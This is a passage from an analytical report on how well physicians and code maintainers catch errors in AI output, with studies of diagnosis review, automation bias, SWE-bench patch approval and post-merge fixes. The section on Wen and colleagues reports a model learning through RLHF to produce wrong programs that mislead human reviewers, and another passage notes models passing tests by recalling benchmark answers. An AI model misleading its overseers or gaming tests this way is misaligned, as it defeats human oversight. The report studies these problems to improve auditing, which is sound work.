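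The eight evaluators compared AMIE's diagnoses with the treating doctor's without being told which was which. They judged the two lists equally good for 67 patients, preferred the doctor's for 18 and preferred AMIE's for 13. On a separate scale from 1 to 5, the top mark was for a sensible list "including the correct diagnosis". If the evaluators knew the final diagnosis, their marks partly repeat the accuracy figures; otherwise, they had to rely on their own view of what was correct.

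These marks are also hard to compare with the outcome because evaluators did not always see the full lists. To hide the source, the researchers cut both lists to the length of the shorter one, usually the doctor's. If a doctor had listed three possibilities, evaluators saw only AMIE's first three, which contained the final diagnosis in 75% of cases, compared with 90% for its full list. An auditor would first have to score the shortened lists against the final diagnosis. With 98 patients, the comparison would then have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.28 between marks and accuracy. If few of the shortened lists were wrong, it would give only a rough estimate of how often evaluators caught a wrong list. Only ten of the full lists were wrong, and if evaluators had marked down five out of ten wrong lists, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

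### What physicians prefer when they don't know the author

Researchers hide the source of a diagnosis because physicians may be biased for or against machines. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) did this in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* with CaBot, an AI system that imitates the case conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each one, an expert reads the description of a difficult case and reasons towards a diagnosis, and the journal publishes this reasoning with the final diagnosis. Five internal medicine physicians read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the original expert, and guessed which was which. They were right in 16 of 62 trials (26%).

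That is well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Even if each of the 31 pairs is counted as one guess, a result this far from 50% would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. The physicians could evidently tell the texts apart, but they tended to think CaBot's was the human one. One physician praised the "human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and found "AI speech patterns" in the expert's. The mistake is understandable, because CaBot is given two published discussions of similar cases to imitate, and its instructions discourage bullet points and concluding summaries.

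For 22 of the cases, the physicians also rated each text from 1 to 5 on the overall quality of its diagnoses, how well it justified them, its citations, and how engaging it would be for a learner. CaBot's texts scored higher on all four. Blinding is supposed to keep prejudice out of such ratings, but these physicians were mostly wrong about the source. If they tended to favour work that they took to be human, this would have raised CaBot's ratings. AMIE's evaluators, by contrast, guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in about 70% of those, so any prejudice against AI could have lowered AMIE's ratings.

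Buckley and colleagues do not report whether physicians gave higher ratings to the discussions that reached the right diagnosis. This may be easy to check by sorting the 44 rated texts into right and wrong, since every case has a published final diagnosis. Until someone does so, CaBot's lead in the ratings could reflect better diagnoses or just better presentation. CaBot can search a library of 1.6 million abstracts up to 25 times for each case, which should help it produce impressive citations whether or not its diagnosis is right. An auditor would also want to know whether the physicians had already read any of the cases in the journal and remembered the answers.

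In another study, physicians' ratings did follow an objective measure, but only for whole models. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 participants with different levels of medical expertise rate analyses of nine cases by language models and by physicians. Models that did better on standard medical tests also seemed more capable to the raters, but the gains in ratings shrank as test scores rose. Raters may find it easier to tell a weak model from a good one than two good ones apart, much as readers in the ACE forecasting tournament were better at recognising poor rationales than excellent ones. Nine cases may also have been too few, or too easy, to separate the best models.

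### Reasoning scores with the answer in view

Scores for reasoning can look like excellent predictors of accuracy if the scorers already know the answer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 300 patients from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. A pair of specialists studied each patient's records and agreed on a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. A jury of three language models then scored the ten models' diagnoses and reasoning from 1 to 5 against the specialists' answer. Across about 3,000 outputs, the scores for diagnosis and reasoning correlated at 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues argue that this rules out superficial pattern-matching by the models.

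The correlation cannot support that conclusion. The jury did not see the patients' records, so it could not check the arguments against the facts. The paper is inconsistent about whether the jury saw the specialists' reasoning, but either way the specialists' answer was the standard for both scores. A juror who ignored the reasoning and gave it the same score as the diagnosis would have produced a correlation of 1.

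Suppose a patient arrives with chest pain and a fever, and the specialists diagnose a blood clot in the lung. One model produces a careful argument for pneumonia, and another produces a weak argument for the clot. A juror who knows the specialists' diagnosis will probably rate the careful argument lower because of it, just as people judge a decision more harshly after it turns out badly. A physician who reads both arguments before the scan may well prefer the one for pneumonia. The correlation of 0.85 could therefore occur whether physicians are very good at spotting the right argument beforehand or unable to do it.

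Human scorers did not agree closely even when they had the same reference answer. After two specialists settled on a diagnosis for a patient, they scored one randomly chosen model output for that patient. Other specialists rescored 30 of these outputs, using the first pair's diagnosis but not the patient's records. Their scores correlated with the first pair's at 0.40 for the diagnosis and 0.31 for the reasoning. If 0.31 is a fair estimate of the reliability of the reasoning scores, the attenuation formula implies that their expected correlation with any outcome is at most about 0.56. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and the second group had less information.

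### How physicians respond to wrong advice

A more direct test of physicians' judgment is to show them right and wrong AI advice and see whether they follow it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes such a test using CORA, an AI system that cites sources for its answers. Physicians gave an answer, saw CORA's and could then change their own. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time and abandoned it in about one case in three.

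Because these two figures are almost equal, when a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, the physician ended up right about 64% of the time, regardless of how often CORA was right. Weighing up the advice was therefore the best policy only if CORA was right in roughly 35% to 65% of these disagreements. Physicians would have done better to always follow CORA if it was right more often than that, or to always ignore it if it was right less often. The figures also leave out cases in which the physician and CORA started with the same wrong answer, so no disagreement would prompt the physician to think again.

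CORA's answers were more often correct when physicians judged that a citation supported them, and physicians were then more willing to correct their own mistakes. But when physicians judged that a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%), about as often as they accepted correct advice overall.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to estimate acceptance when an experiment does not record people's first answers, by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. If 40% of the control group disagreed with the AI system and only 10% of the advised group did, the estimated acceptance rate is 30 of those 40 percentage points, or 75%. This method works for groups, but it cannot identify which individual overseers are good at rejecting errors.

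Training in the use of AI does not seem to prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which physicians in Pakistan worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received only sound recommendations, while the other received deliberate errors in three of the six. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the sound advice and 73.3% with the partly wrong advice, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, accuracy on those three cases was about 23 percentage points lower. Since both groups had AI advice, the comparison does not show how well the physicians would have done alone.

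Warning physicians that an AI recommendation may be wrong can improve their diagnostic reasoning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average verdict of three language models from different families. That group scored significantly higher for diagnostic reasoning. Because it saw both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light will also fail whenever the models behind it share ChatGPT's error.

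In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's response before their second attempt at a case and its reasoning before their third. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. Yet they were far more likely to rate a response negatively when it was biased (odds ratio 29, with a plausible range from 7 to 120). They evidently noticed that something was wrong with the advice, but a physician can recognise a bad suggestion without knowing the right diagnosis. An overseer who only has to approve or reject a model's answers could therefore do better than these physicians' own answers suggest.

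Doctors may also be unable to detect an error from the AI's reasoning. AMIE's stated confidence tended to rise during its conversations whether or not its leading diagnosis was right, and Brodeur and colleagues doubt that showing doctors its reasoning would make them more accurate.

Experience helps more clearly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

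| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. An organisation that tested its staff only with a reliable AI system would therefore not discover how much their accuracy differed when the system was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

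Some cases are so hard that physicians have little basis for rejecting bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a randomised experiment, 228 physicians chose treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician received imperfect AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case. Without advice, they chose the optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). An audit can also withhold advice at random, with little extra effort, to measure how well overseers do unaided on the same kind of case.

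Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that language models shift towards diagnoses a clinician has already mentioned, so a model's later agreement with that clinician is not an independent second opinion.

### Experts as a substitute for outcomes

When researchers can't wait for outcomes, they often ask experts to grade the recommendations instead. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) had experts grade an AI system's initial recommendations and physicians' final ones for virtual urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. The researchers did not follow the patients to find out which recommendations were right.

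For some questions, an expert's grade is better evidence than an outcome. Prescribing an antibiotic for an ordinary cold is a mistake even though the patient will almost certainly recover, and failing to ask about allergies is a mistake even if the patient has none. Experts can recognise these mistakes immediately. But whether a sore throat was bacterial is a question of fact. Experts who have only the record of the visit may share the treating physician's misconceptions, so an audit that relied on their grades would measure whether the physician agreed with other physicians.

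Results can also depend on which experts do the grading. In the Johannesburg study, the specialists' reference diagnoses were opinions based on the same hospital records that the models received, and the researchers left out outpatient scans taken after discharge. For the 20 cases in which the models and the specialists disagreed most, panels of the most senior physicians made a fresh diagnosis. Against these new diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists, and the models averaged 2.93 out of 5 compared with the specialists' 2.57. Some of the models' apparent worst failures may therefore have been the specialists' mistakes.

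This does not establish that the models were right. The senior physicians could see both the specialists' and the models' diagnoses, and the models' diagnoses may have swayed them. The choice of cases also favoured the models. In the 20 cases, most models contradicted the specialists, and any mistakes the specialists made would be concentrated in such cases, so the results are weak evidence about the other 280. A laboratory culture or a later scan might have settled some of the disputes.

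CaBot's results on rare diseases allow a rough comparison between expert opinion and firmer evidence. Buckley and colleagues gave CaBot the referral letters of 72 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme. The network had diagnosed 26 of them by evaluating them, and CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 13 of these cases (50%). For the other 46, the network had only suggested a diagnosis from their records, and CaBot named the same disease or gene in 33 (72%). The gap could be due to chance (p is about 0.07) or to differences between the patients. But one would also expect it if AI systems and experts who read similar records tend to reach the same conclusions, including the same wrong ones. AMIE's slightly better results on untested diagnoses also fit this explanation.

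Auditors should therefore record the evidence for each final diagnosis and score overseers separately on cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis. They should keep the other cases too, because doctors order tests mainly when in doubt, and auditing only tested patients would bring back the problem of selective outcomes.

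## Maintainers' verdicts on AI code that passes its tests

Programmers can check much of their work within minutes by running it, so an audit of code reviewers need not take years the way an audit of cancer screening does. But code can pass every test and still be wrong, and reviewers may reject working code because it is badly written.

### How a change gets into a project

Suppose a free program that sorts lists of names crashes when the list is empty. A user describes the fault in a public report, called an *issue*. Another programmer writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code, and submits it in a *pull request*, a request that the project adopt it. The people who run the project, its *maintainers*, read the patch and often ask for changes. If they are satisfied, they *merge* it, which makes it part of the program.

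Most projects also have automated *tests*, short programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. One test might give the sorting program an empty list and check that it returns an empty list. Others check that a patch has not broken anything that used to work.

The well-known benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses such tests to grade AI systems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each of the 500 problems comes from an issue that one of 12 open-source projects has already fixed. An AI system receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. It solves the problem if its patch passes the tests for the fix and the tests for existing functionality.

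### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these test results with maintainers' verdicts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged.

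The maintainers approved each patch or requested changes, much as they would in ordinary work. They did not have the projects' usual automated checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore any rule that a patch must come with its own tests, because nobody had properly asked the AI models to write any.

METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI model had written each patch, since knowing this could have influenced their verdicts. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) had 125 people, mostly master's students, choose between two patches for a security flaw, then told them that a person had written one and an AI model the other. Some switched to the supposedly human patch, although AI models had written both. Even without being told the source, a maintainer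 may remember a merged patch or recognise an AI model's style.

Across 95 problems, the AI models' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than their test pass rate. This figure includes an adjustment for how often the maintainers rejected human patches. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply roughly these averages:

| | Passed the tests | Approved | Approved, after adjustment |
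|---|---|---|---|
| AI patches | 58% | 23% | 34% |
| Merged human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |

The maintainers therefore approved about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, or 59% after the adjustment. METR summarises the adjusted result by saying that roughly half of these patches would not be merged.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest's larger gap reflects higher project standards or a stricter reviewer.

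The results are weak evidence about today's AI systems. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and each had one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, also says that AI capabilities are growing so quickly that even large gaps soon close, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

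### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections:

- *Core functionality*: the patch does not fix the issue, or has bugs of its own.
- *Breaks other code*: the patch damages something unrelated.
- *Code quality*: the patch is long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Maintainers approved many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also more often found that its test-passing patches did not work properly. Fewer of Claude Opus 4's patches failed the tests, and more failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models in this area.

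An auditor would have to check these reasons in different ways. If a maintainer says that a patch still crashes on an empty list, anyone can check by running it on one. Auditors could write a test for each such fault and quickly learn how often the maintainers were right, though METR does not report doing this. A complaint about code quality is partly a prediction that the code will be hard to work with, and the evidence for that comes later, for instance if people have to repair or undo the change.

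### Rejecting patches that the projects had merged

The maintainers approved 68% of the human patches, though their own projects had accepted all of them. If the original decisions were right, the maintainers rejected almost a third of the good patches, a sensitivity of 68%.

Part of this is inconsistency between reviewers, but the study also differed from the original reviews. The maintainers reviewed old code without their usual tools, and a project's standards may have changed since the merge. Other differences should have made approval more likely. Human contributors had often already revised these patches to satisfy a reviewer, and the maintainers may have recognised some of them.

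Most of the disagreement seems to have been about minor details. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. The human patches averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them were rated at least 80%. METR therefore also counted every test-passing patch rated above 80% as a success. Even then, the AI models' scores were only about half as high as their test scores, so objections to minor details do not explain the whole gap.

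Reviewers also disagree when the only question is whether a patch is correct. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), 35 professional developers judged 189 patches generated by repair programs, with five developers assigned to each patch. All five agreed on 118 patches (62%), according to a later review, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). These developers did not maintain the projects, so they may have been less sure than maintainers of what the code was supposed to do.

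### What the adjustment assumes

METR adjusts for the maintainers' strictness by dividing the AI models' approval rate by 0.68. To see what this assumes, let q be the share of test-passing AI patches that deserve to be merged, and f the chance that a maintainer approves one that does not. Then

approval rate = q × 0.68 + (1 − q) × f

Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer only if maintainers never approve a bad patch. In that case, a 40% approval rate means that 59% of the patches deserved merging. If maintainers approve 10% of bad patches, the figure falls to 52%, and if they approve 20%, it falls to 42%. The adjustment corrects for good patches that maintainers rejected but not for bad ones they approved, so it may overstate how well the AI models did.

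The method also assumes that maintainers are as likely to approve a good AI patch as a good human one. If they recognised some of the human patches and approved them for that reason, 68% is too high a baseline for AI patches, and the adjustment is too small.

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Even if f is zero, the share of AI patches that deserved merging would be 74% at the low end of that range and 50% at the high end. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

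There is a little evidence that f is low for patches with obvious faults. The maintainers also reviewed 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. But patches that fail the tests may be easier to recognise as wrong than patches that pass.

### When the test result is wrong

An auditor who treated the tests as the outcome would judge the maintainers unfairly, because the maintainers were also judging code quality, which the tests don't measure, and because the tests are sometimes wrong. Every rejection of a test-passing patch would count as a mistake, and the maintainers' sensitivity would be only about 40%.

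Some tests fail patches that work. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the issue. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three.

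AI models can sometimes pass unfair tests by remembering the official solution. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. A model may therefore pass because it has seen the answer, while an equally good patch from a model that hasn't seen it fails.

This can be consistent with the maintainers' finding of only one valid patch among 27 problems that the tests had marked as failures. OpenAI chose to examine problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests. A patch that fails a flawed test can also still be wrong. And with only 27 problems, the true share with a wrongly failed patch could plausibly be as high as 19%.

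Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass.

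Researchers have tried to solve this problem by writing stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, called SWE-ABS. About 20% of the passing patches from the 30 best AI agents fail them, according to Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*. But stricter tests also introduce new mistakes. When Shen and colleagues rechecked the results for 90 patches, they changed 11. Eight correct patches had failed, mostly because a test required a detail such as the wording of a message. Three wrong patches had passed because no test covered an input that they mishandled. Even of the 55 patches finally classed as wrong, 32 had failed a test for something the issue may not have required.

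Automatically generated tests may find even less. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, they identified fewer than a fifth of the patches that the developers had judged incorrect. However, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that generated tests have exposed mistakes in patches that people had accepted as correct. An auditor would do well to use both generated tests and human judgment.

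For some patches, direct measurement is better than either tests or a maintainer's verdict. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines patches by AI agents meant to make programs faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower on the main task measured.

### Reviewers against known mistakes

To measure both sensitivity and specificity, researchers need some code they already know is correct and some they know is wrong. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) used such code in an experiment with 86 Python programmers, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An *assertion* is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it is not. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

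The mistakes could be subtle. For example, one function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. An AI model's assertion for it compared only numbers with different values. For the list [3, 3], the function would correctly return true, but the assertion would wrongly report an error.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain English did not help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgments than good ones did, and made the programmers more confident than they were with no explanation.

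Reviewers may do worse when developers train an AI model on signals that resemble human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten students with Python experience to judge programs written by a small AI model, allowing ten minutes per program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. The researchers then checked the students' verdicts against an average of 34 hidden tests per problem.

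The researchers compared the model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for writing programs that passed two very simple tests, which is roughly how the students checked them. On problems the model got wrong both times, the students approved 29.6% of its programs before this training and 47.9% after. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs, so they had not become careless.

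The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the hidden tests. If their mistakes had been independent, the attenuation formula suggests that the correlation with the tests would have been about 0.79, the square root of 0.63. The students evidently made many of the same mistakes, so adding more students would have helped only a little.

Researchers can also test reviewers by planting bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, yet AI critics caught substantially more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the human reviewers writing shorter reviews, and then to gaps in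 their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but less often when they worked with a person.

Reviewers' verdicts on planted bugs can be checked immediately, but they don't show how many ordinary bugs the reviewers would catch. These contractors had tried to choose bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss, and their bugs were harder for people to find than the ones reviewers had already caught in ChatGPT's work. In addition, a test in which all the code has bugs measures only specificity, so a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

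Like human reviewers, AI reviewers tend to accept plausible mistakes. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review the 90 patches at three levels of effort. The table pools all 810 reviews.

| Reviewers | What they judged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 programmers | AI-written assertions | 74% | 49% |
| Ten students | Programs before training | Not reported | 70% |
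| Ten students | Programs after training | Not reported | 52% |
| Claude models | Patches that passed the original tests | 91% | 41% |

These tasks differ too much for the table to serve as a ranking of the reviewers. The table may also understate the Claude models' specificity, since some of the patches they were supposed to reject were arguably acceptable.

Still, the figures allow a rough estimate of what review adds once code has passed its tests. Shen and colleagues calculate that about 17% of the passing patches for Django, the project they studied, fail the stricter tests. Out of 1,000 such patches, 830 would be right. Reviewers as accurate as the 86 programmers would approve 614 right patches and 87 wrong ones. This would raise the share of right patches from 83% to 88%, but the reviewers would also reject 216 right patches. Reviewers as accurate as the Claude models would reach the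 same 88% while rejecting only 75 right patches.

Experienced maintainers working on their own projects may do much better, but none of these experiments tested them. Researchers could now do so with fairly little work by running SWE-ABS's stricter tests on the patches that the four maintainers have already judged, since SWE-ABS covers the benchmark from which METR took its problems. They would need to exclude rejections based only on code quality and check the disputed test results by hand.

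## What happens to AI code after reviewers approve it

No project ever used the AI patches that maintainers judged for METR, so nobody could see how well those patches worked in practice. But coding agents also contribute to live projects, and after a maintainer merges their work, later events can show whether approving it was a mistake. A project's history records how people later changed the code but seldom why, so researchers have to infer which merged contributions caused problems.

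### Reverts, fixes and warnings

Suppose a maintainer merges a patch that makes a sorting program ignore capitalization, and a week later a user complains that it now mishandles accented names. The developers can undo the patch (a *revert*) or write another patch to repair it (a *follow-up fix*). Even if nobody complains, a *static analyser*, a program that inspects code without running it, may flag suspicious code in the patch.

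Researchers usually find reverts by searching the messages that programmers attach to their changes. This search misses cases where a programmer rewrites faulty lines without saying so, and it can pick up messages about other changes. Teams also revert sound code, for example when it conflicts with an upcoming release.

Researchers count a later bug fix as a follow-up if it edits the same files as the approved change. This method includes many unrelated fixes, since one file can contain dozens of functions, and it misses repairs made in other files.

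Both methods depend on someone noticing the fault. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a patch to wavesurfer.js, a program that displays audio. The project's owner had OpenAI's Codex agent write code to store the results of a calculation so that zooming in would not repeat it. The owner merged the patch after four minutes. The new code checks a value that it never sets, so for some audio the program repeats the calculation every time. Users may not notice, because the program is only slower than it should be.

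Static analysers do not need anyone to notice a fault, but many of their warnings concern style or harmless code.

### Fixes within a month

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents (Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 5,044 by people, all from popular open-source projects. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they are weak evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026.

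The researchers first looked for bug fixes that might have repaired an agent's change. A bug fix was a candidate if the same project merged it within 30 days of the agent's change and it edited at least one of the same files. Of the 4,505 agent changes with a full 30 days of records, 22.9% had a candidate. Two of the researchers then read 50 pairs of changes to decide whether the later one repaired the earlier one, and agreed on 45 of them (kappa 0.77). Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, judged the remaining pairs. Only 4.5% of the agent changes had a verified fix, so counting every candidate as a fix would have given a rate five times as high.

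One researcher rechecked samples of the model's classifications. For agents' changes, 27 of the 30 fixes the model had identified were real, and the result was the same for people's changes. The researchers lower their estimate to 4.1% to allow for false matches. They make no similar allowance for fixes the model missed, which could matter more. The model dismissed roughly 2,250 pairs, and if 5% of those were real fixes, the researchers would have missed about 110, compared with the 263 they found.

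The researchers compared agents with people over a shorter period that both sets of changes covered. In that period, 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's had a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. Fixes were rare enough that odds and probabilities are almost the same, so an agent's change was about 1.6 times as likely to need one.

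Some of this difference could arise because repairs take little effort. The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes. Teams that can hand small faults to an agent may repair some that other teams would leave alone.

Changes that later needed a fix differed little from the rest at the time of the merge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared the time under review, the number of separate edits (*commits*), the amount of rewriting after submission and the number of review comments and similar items. Across all projects, the differences were small or negligible. Within a single project, however, a change with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. That would raise a 4% risk to about 20%, but tenfold differences are unusual because most changes have only a few commits.

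The code itself may be more informative. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a model by Rahman and Shihab that uses the changed code to predict whether anyone will modify it later, with an *AUC* (area under the curve) of 0.671. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen piece of code that someone later modified than to one that nobody modified. The model therefore ranks about two pairs in three correctly, compared with half for guessing.

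People modify code for many reasons besides faults, so the figure does not show how well the model would predict fixes. Suppose it predicted fixes equally well and its scores followed bell curves. Out of 1,000 merged changes, 45 would need a fix. Reviewers who took a second look at the 200 highest-scoring changes would see about 18 of those 45.

Because fixes are rare, an audit of individual reviewers would need many cases. Suppose 2.3% of one reviewer's approved changes later need a fix, compared with 3.7% of another's. A study would need about 2,500 approvals from each reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

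Many more faults may go unnoticed. *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran 30 merged patches meant to speed up programs and found that 14 changed the program's behaviour in ways left out of their descriptions. In ten of the 14, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs it was supposed to handle. The sample included only patches that were easy to re-run, so ten in 30 is not a general fault rate, but it is far higher than the share of changes with a verified fix.

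### Fixed more often, reverted less often

Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from an overlapping collection, 33,596 of them by the same five agents, and reached a seemingly opposite result. For each merged change, Kraishan took the file it had altered most and searched the messages on that file's changes over the next 90 days for mentions of a revert.

| Author of the change | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert message within 90 days |
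|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| People | Not comparable | 11.5% |

*Fix rates from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, revert rates from Kraishan*

By this measure, projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. The revert rates for the other three agents did not differ detectably from the rate for people. Yet Codex also had the highest rate of verified fixes.

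Both results can be true. Developers tend to repair changes they want to keep and revert those they don't, so an agent's work could need more repairs and still be reverted less often.

The revert measure also has a weakness that probably explains part of the contrast. A revert message may concern a different change to the same file. If twenty people edit a file, one of them may well undo something within 90 days, however good the patch was. The measure therefore partly reflects how often people edit the file.

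The agents and the people did not work on the same projects. The human changes came from 810 projects, in which all the agents together opened 9,750 pull requests. Codex alone had 17,756 merged changes in the revert analysis, so at least 8,000 of them came from projects with no human changes. Suppose a revert message follows 15% of changes in busy projects and 5% in quiet ones, whoever wrote them. If 65% of people's changes and 11% of Codex's were in busy projects, the revert rates would be 11.5% and 6.1%, which are the rates Kraishan found, even if the changes were equally good.

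Codex users may also handle faults differently. Among the speed-up patches in *Merged, Not Measured*, the person who ran Codex usually merged its patches too, while someone else always merged Devin's. A programmer working alone may fix a mistake without recording a revert.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide better evidence about agents and people because they compare changes within the same projects and check that each fix belongs to the change. They still cannot rule out that people gave agents different kinds of work. Kraishan is right to warn against treating all AI code as one category, but the ranking of the products depends on which outcome is measured.

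### The placebo check

Developers who are busier than usual produce more of everything, including bug fixes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to avoid mistaking those extra fixes for a sign of poor quality. The study looks at a software company that had told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

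The researchers could not see which files each change edited, so they counted a follow-up fix whenever the same author opened a bug fix in the same code repository within seven days. This happened after 45.5% of changes. They then compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. Bug fixes followed the AI-written changes 5.3 percentage points more often.

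Taken alone, this suggests that AI-written code had more faults. But the researchers also counted how often the code's author opened a pull request for a new feature. This count served as a *placebo outcome*, which shows how large a difference appears when the suspected cause cannot be responsible. A fault in earlier code gives an author no reason to start a new feature, but an author having a productive week may well start one.

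New features followed AI-written changes 4.8 points more often, so most of the excess in fixes seems to come from busier authors. Subtracting those 4.8 points from the excess in fixes leaves 0.5 points. The researchers estimate the remaining difference at 0.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.78).

The placebo check explains away an alarming figure, but it does not establish that AI-written code was just as sound. The plausible range for the remaining difference, calculated from the p-value, is about −2 to 2.5 points, which easily includes the 1.3-point gap between agents and people in the open-source projects. The check also assumes that faults do not affect the number of new features. If repairing faults left authors less time for features, the placebo outcome would understate how busy they were.

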